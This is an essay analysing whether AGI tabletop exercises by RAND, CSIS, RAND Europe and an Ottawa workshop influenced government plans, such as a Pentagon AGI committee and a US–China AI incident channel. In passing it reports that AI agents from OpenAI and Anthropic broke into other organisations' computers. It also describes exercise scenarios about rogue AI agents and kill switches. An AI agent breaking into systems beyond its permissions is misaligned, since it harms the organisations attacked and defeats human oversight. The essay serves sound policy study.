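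The critics could point out that RAND's near dates are closer to AI company leaders' forecasts than to most others, and that players in Two Moonshots recommended giving the companies capital, energy and data. But those players also wanted the government to be able to check a company's claims, and RAND warned in its own review of forecasts that AI companies have reasons to exaggerate. Mitre and Predd argue that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and militaries whether or not companies reach AGI soon, so their case does not depend on a company's forecast. Donors who fear AGI and companies that want to build it may both expect it soon, but they often want different things from governments.

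Funding is also a poor guide to what researchers conclude. Open Philanthropy supports Harold Trinkunas, one of the Stanford researchers, whose team found that an AI weapon's accuracy made no difference to the players. The CSIS study, which played down the dangers of AI and called for more Pentagon experiments with it, was funded by the Carnegie Corporation and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. That funding is as open to suspicion as RAND's, but in both cases the funders may have chosen researchers who already shared their interests.

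Comparing AGI exercises whose hosts have different backers would be more informative. The Ottawa workshop, which a Canadian government office co-hosted, allows a partial comparison. Its organisers warned that AGI could be as little as one to two years away. That makes it less likely that RAND's donors explain why RAND also uses near dates for AGI, although both groups could have taken their dates from the same companies.

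## Whether exercises changed what agencies planned

No public document appears to show a government changing a plan because of an AGI exercise. Governments have taken steps that resemble what players asked for, including a Pentagon committee on AGI and an American channel to Beijing for AI incidents, but other explanations fit both at least as well.

### Four links between an exercise and a plan

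To show that an exercise changed a government's plans, the public record would need to contain a chain of four things:

- officials took part in the exercise
- the organisers published a finding
- an official document took up that finding and named the exercise
- money, legal authority or a working plan followed

An official document that names the exercise is the best evidence that it influenced an agency's plans rather than matched them by coincidence. Most of what players ask for is sensible, and many other people have asked for it too, so an agency that buys faster tools for tracing cyberattacks may never have heard of Robot Insurgency. Even a citation isn't proof, because officials also cite studies to defend decisions they have already made.

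The chain of public evidence will miss some influence, so an exercise may have had an effect even if the chain stops early. A Treasury official could add a page to a classified plan after a RAND session, and nobody outside would know. RAND keeps its players' names private, and the Ottawa workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

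| Exercise | Last link on the public record | Later government action that could seem to follow from it |
|---|---|---|
| White House Situation Room, 2022 | Officials took part | Controls on chip exports to China |
| Ottawa workshop, March 2025 | Published finding | A national security strategy that mentions frontier AI |
| RAND's Day After series | Published findings | A Pentagon committee on AGI; a channel to Beijing for AI incidents |
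| RAND Europe, report of July 2026 | Published finding | None apparent |
| CSIS's Red Kraken, July 2026 | Published finding | Cybersecurity bills that CSIS supports |

### The Situation Room exercise and chip exports

Jake Sullivan's 2022 exercise had the best chance of affecting policy, because the departments that would carry out any decision sent people to the meetings. But the results are secret, so the public record shows only that officials took part.

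Sullivan's account suggests that the exercise did not prompt the Biden administration's restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, which came in the same year. In The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, an interview from January 2026, he said the scenarios he was describing were premised on the export controls continuing. The exercise might still have encouraged the administration to keep or tighten the controls, but Sullivan did not claim this in the interview.

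Sullivan was asked whether he had run a scenario in which the AI industry's interests won out over the government's. He said he had not considered that the United States might undo its own controls, which was perhaps "a failure of imination on my part". He had reason to assume the controls would last, since Trump's first administration had followed a similar policy to Biden's. President Trump has since let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second-most powerful chip, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut. Any plan that relied on the controls would have needed rewriting within a year of Sullivan leaving office.

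RAND's players could make the same mistake, because RAND tells them to treat anything the briefing leaves out as unchanged. Intelligence Rising handles this better, with a dice roll for an American presidential election every second turn.

Sullivan's concerns did not carry over to the next administration either. TIME reported that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not mention AGI or the risk of losing control of superhuman AI. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House, told the magazine that most people in the administration thought the idea of AI rapidly improving itself was overblown.

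On 29 September 2026, the White House announced an executive order on superintelligence and an agreement with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The president then chose four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it depends on the powers its members already hold. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations. Those disclosures explain the White House's actions better than an exercise held four years earlier under a different president.

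### Canada after the Ottawa workshop

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the country's exercise, a workshop in Ottawa. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the federal foresight agency, led two of the discussion groups. The office therefore didn't have to wait for the public report, which came out in 2026, to learn what was discussed.

In October 2026 the same office published *The Plan for a Stronger Canada*, Canada's first national security policy in more than 20 years. It lists frontier AI among the country's challenges, alongside great power rivalry, authoritarian aggression, climate change and pandemics. Most officials drafting such a list would have included frontier AI without any workshop, because over the summer AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, including those of an allied government. An official who had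 attended the workshop could still have been the one who added it.

The remedy in that passage is also a poor match for what participants in Ottawa recommended. It says Canada needs reliable intelligence, secure telecommunications and its own access to data storage. The participants' strongest recommendation was for international agreements to prevent uncontrolled superintelligence.

The opening themes of Canada's separate AI strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, are no easier to connect to the workshop. The government presents the strategy under the slogan "AI for All" and acknowledges uncertainty about jobs, privacy and security, concerns that would come up in almost any consultation on AI.

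The workshop has had a clearer effect on public debate. A commentary from RAS-NSA, a Canadian research network on strategy, cites it to argue that the risks of advanced AI are not science fiction. The commentary also says that more than thirty members of parliament and senators from different parties have called superintelligence a national security priority.

The commentary says that the exercise, co-hosted by the Privy Council Office, "concluded governments must prepare now" for human-level or superhuman AI within five years. Readers could easily think that the Privy Council Office had adopted this conclusion, but it comes from the report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who note that the report does not necessarily reflect the views of all the participants or their organisations.

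### European officials and American lawmakers

RAND Europe also developed its exercises with a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. Shamir and colleagues say they designed the sessions to help senior officials engage practically with AI risks, so they promised training rather than new plans. Their report came out on 1 July 2026, and no government in the three countries appears to have announced a measure that cites it, though only a few months have passed.

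One finding was that national agencies lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so the players did not know what to protect first. If Germany, the Netherlands or France orders such an assessment, its terms of reference should show whether the exercise was a reason for it. The UK AI Security Institute could also say whether it has used the findings in its work.

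The members of Congress who played Red Kraken have more direct power, since they can write legislation themselves. After the game, CSIS asked Congress to pass or extend several laws:

- a lasting renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress has kept alive with short extensions
- the Guaranteeing Universal Access to Cybersecurity Act, which seeks to raise federal funding and restore a centre through which states share information about threats
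- the PILLAR Act, which would extend cybersecurity grants for state and local governments through fiscal year 2035

The second bill dates from June 2026, before the game on 21 July, so the game cannot have inspired it. If the bill passed, the game might have persuaded a few legislators to vote for it, but the vote alone would not show that.

CSIS also suggests that the PILLAR Act's grants could include matching incentives for ports and transport authorities, which would address problems that emerged in the game. The influence of this suggestion would be easier to trace. If a member who had played Red Kraken added such a clause after July, the game would be a likely source, and a statement by that member would confirm or rule this out.

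### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation law that Congress passed in December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to chair it, and its members include the armed services' second-ranking officers. The committee must write a policy for AI systems that approach or reach AGI, study how adversaries might pursue AGI, and develop ways to defend against their use of it.

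The Defense Department's steering committee on AGI is the strongest case in which legal authority came after the exercises. RAND had been running sessions for about a year when Congress passed the law requiring the committee, which is the kind of preparation RAND's researchers want. But section 1535 doesn't mention any exercise, and neither does DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), which describes the committee's duties and the adversaries lawmakers had in mind.

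The dates also weaken the case. Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill for an *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025) on 31 July 2025, with the same deadline of 1 April 2026. RAND published its first after-action report in October, so the report cannot have inspired the bill, although an official who had played in an exercise earlier in the year could have talked to Rounds's staff.

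Lobbying is a simpler explanation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, lists the committee among five "policy wins" in the law and says it helped shape the versions in both chambers. The law was also a convenient place for such a provision. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold describe the defence bill as one of the few that Congress must pass every year, and count nearly two dozen AI provisions in this one.

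Section 1535 also grants only modest authority. It provides no dedicated staff or budget, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, and it expires at the end of 2027. The committee must meet at least once every three months, so it could comply by meeting three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. The law calls for policies and strategies but does not mention the crisis playbooks that RAND's players wanted. There appears to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon has set up the committee.

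A later proposal would have tied exercises to plans by law. In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) to the next year's defence bill. It would require the Pentagon's chief AI officer to do the following:

- run classified and unclassified wargames and tabletop exercises on how AGI could cause a national security crisis or put existing military plans at risk
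- write response plans for those scenarios, including how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and the companies that run large computing clusters
- identify gaps in the Pentagon's legal powers, relationships and staff that would prevent it from carrying out the plans
- prepare, within a year, to work the findings into the military's contingency and campaign plans

A law like this would require officials to connect exercises to plans, so outsiders would not have to guess whether one led to the other. The amendment also defines AGI, which section 1535 does not, and would have the Pentagon describe several tiers of it. That would help with a problem RAND found in Two Moonshots, where players' advice depended on what each meant by AGI.

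However, the amendment doesn't cite RAND or any other exercise host. It is also only a proposal, which a single member can offer, and many such amendments never make it into the final law.

### The channel to Beijing

In the spring of 2025, all four groups in Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, an unusual request at the time. In September 2026, according to Axios, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents.

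But the governments had other reasons to set up a channel, including their leaders' talks in Beijing in May 2026 and the July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Crisis hotlines between rival powers also go back to the Cold War, so diplomats could have thought of one without a tabletop exercise. The governments also announced their channel publicly, while the players had wanted a back channel.

The match is only weak evidence that the exercises had influence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose somebody who had not yet heard of the channel thought there was a 10 percent chance that RAND's exercises were influencing American policy on this point. Suppose also that a channel had a 60 percent chance of appearing by late 2026 if the exercises had influence, and a 50 percent chance if they had none. The announcement should then raise the estimate to about 12 percent. These numbers are invented,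 but the estimate will change little whenever the channel was nearly as likely without the exercises as with them.

A more distinctive match would be much stronger evidence. Players who suspected a rogue agent wanted to work with China to lock down networks before it spread. A matching term in the channel would be a joint procedure for isolating networks. If that term had a 20 percent chance of appearing if the exercises had influence and a 2 percent chance otherwise, the same person should raise their estimate that the exercises had influence from 10 percent to about 53 percent.

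Direct evidence that the exercise led to the channel would make this arithmetic unnecessary. A briefing paper for the talks might cite the exercise, or an American negotiator might say publicly that playing it led them to propose the channel. An earlier draft of the American position without the channel and a later one with it would also help, if the later draft's writers had played in between.

It is also unclear whether the exercise influenced a bill on AI shutdown. Players in all four groups wanted a way to switch off dangerous machines, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced a bill to require a kill switch on advanced AI. Lieu also attended a forum on AGI in September 2025 at which RAND experts were present. But people have discussed off switches for AI for decades, and the bill covers AI systems, while the players mainly discussed robots and vehicles. *AI companies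 plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that experts doubt that switching off all AI systems would be workable.

### Evidence that little changed

The same forum produced the most direct assessment of American preparations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on the meeting, which brought about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society to the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. It concludes that the US government has not yet developed robust contingency plans for future AI systems that create systemic risks. It describes existing efforts as fragmented and mostly concerned with current AI.

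By the following month RAND had held 52 Day After sessions, but after a year of exercises people at the forum knew of no plans they considered robust. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because participants might not have known about classified plans, and a government would rarely finish a contingency plan within a year of first discussing the problem. RAND had also not yet published any of its after-action reports.

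Participants at the forum recommended more wargames, and the Federation of American Scientists lists regular wargames by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies among its policy options. CSIS and CNAS have also called for further exercises. Recommending another exercise is easy and commits nobody to a policy, so it is poor evidence that earlier ones worked.

ARI thinks the problem is how the Pentagon uses wargames in general. Its *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026) says there is no department-wide way to turn their lessons into policy, and that the central database is full of half-documented games. ARI's *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready* adds that the department does not measure what its wargames achieve, and that the officials from other agencies who would approve an operation rarely play. It opens with an imagined game in which generals send substitutes and the report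 ends up in a stack of papers awaiting the secretary.

That opening is an illustration, and ARI is campaigning for a new centre to run such games, so it has a reason to stress the failures. ARI is also criticizing the military's own wargames, not exercises on AGI. Think tanks have an advantage over the Pentagon in that they can publish their results and brief any interested agency. But if the Pentagon often ignores games it ordered itself, it has even less reason to act on a think tank's game.

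ARI's example of success is the US Navy, whose officers spent years between the world wars playing games about a war with Japan. They learned that aircraft carriers could operate independently of the battle line, and dropped an unworkable plan to sail straight across the Pacific. The link from game to plan is unusually clear because the Navy ran the games, wrote the plans and employed the players, some of whom later held commands in the war. It also had two decades to repeat the games. RAND's players typically spend two hours on a scenario and then go back to departments that had no part in designing it.

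Exercises that influence plans can also do harm. ARI warns of "negative learning", in which players take wrong lessons from a flawed game. The Japanese navy rigged its games before Midway, and those games affected its plans. An agency that rewrote its plans around a scripted AGI crisis would be relying on the script, so organisers should want officials to check an exercise's findings before acting on them.

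### What companies are rehearsing

No government appears to have announced its own AGI exercise in late 2026. The exercises in the news were the AI companies' own rehearsals, which Lawson criticised. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios without treating them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

According to Curi, company executives believe that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws that American leaders will turn to after a disaster. RAND also expects AI policy to follow crises. If so, an exercise might have no visible effect for years, then matter a great deal in the week when officials need a plan and use whichever draft they have. A Democratic aide told Curi that the parties had cooperated during the pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis, which suggests that an AI crisis could also produce legislation.

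The companies would probably have the advantage in that week, because they know the technology and employ lobbyists, while officials who played a RAND scenario may have changed jobs. A draft that exists only in a think tank's report would also go unused unless an official remembered it.

The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches of 2026 were a small test of whether officials had such plans. Published accounts describe security alerts, company investigations and an email to a public inbox, but not officials using a playbook from an exercise. Neither breach was a national emergency, though, so officials might reasonably have left a plan for one unused.

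### How organisers could trace their influence

Organisers could check whether an exercise influenced an agency's plans without publishing players' names. They could ask every player, six months and a year after each session, whether the exercise had changed a document, a budget request or a decision, and ask for enough detail to check the answer. Players tend to be polite to their hosts, so "it was useful" should not count as evidence of influence. If a document is secret, the agency could confirm that it exists and that the exercise contributed to it, without revealing its contents.

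RAND could go further and randomly choose which interested offices play this year and which play next year, then compare how many in each group wrote a new plan for an AI crisis. The comparison would detect only a large effect. If 2 of 20 offices wrote a plan without playing and 8 of 20 did after playing, the difference would fall just short of statistical significance. This comparison would still be much better evidence than a single case where a later policy matched a player's request.

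The Pentagon committee's January 2027 report could provide earlier evidence. Section 1535 requires the deputy secretary to publish its unclassified part. If that part names an exercise and explains what the committee learned from it, the report would be the first public link between these exercises and an official document.
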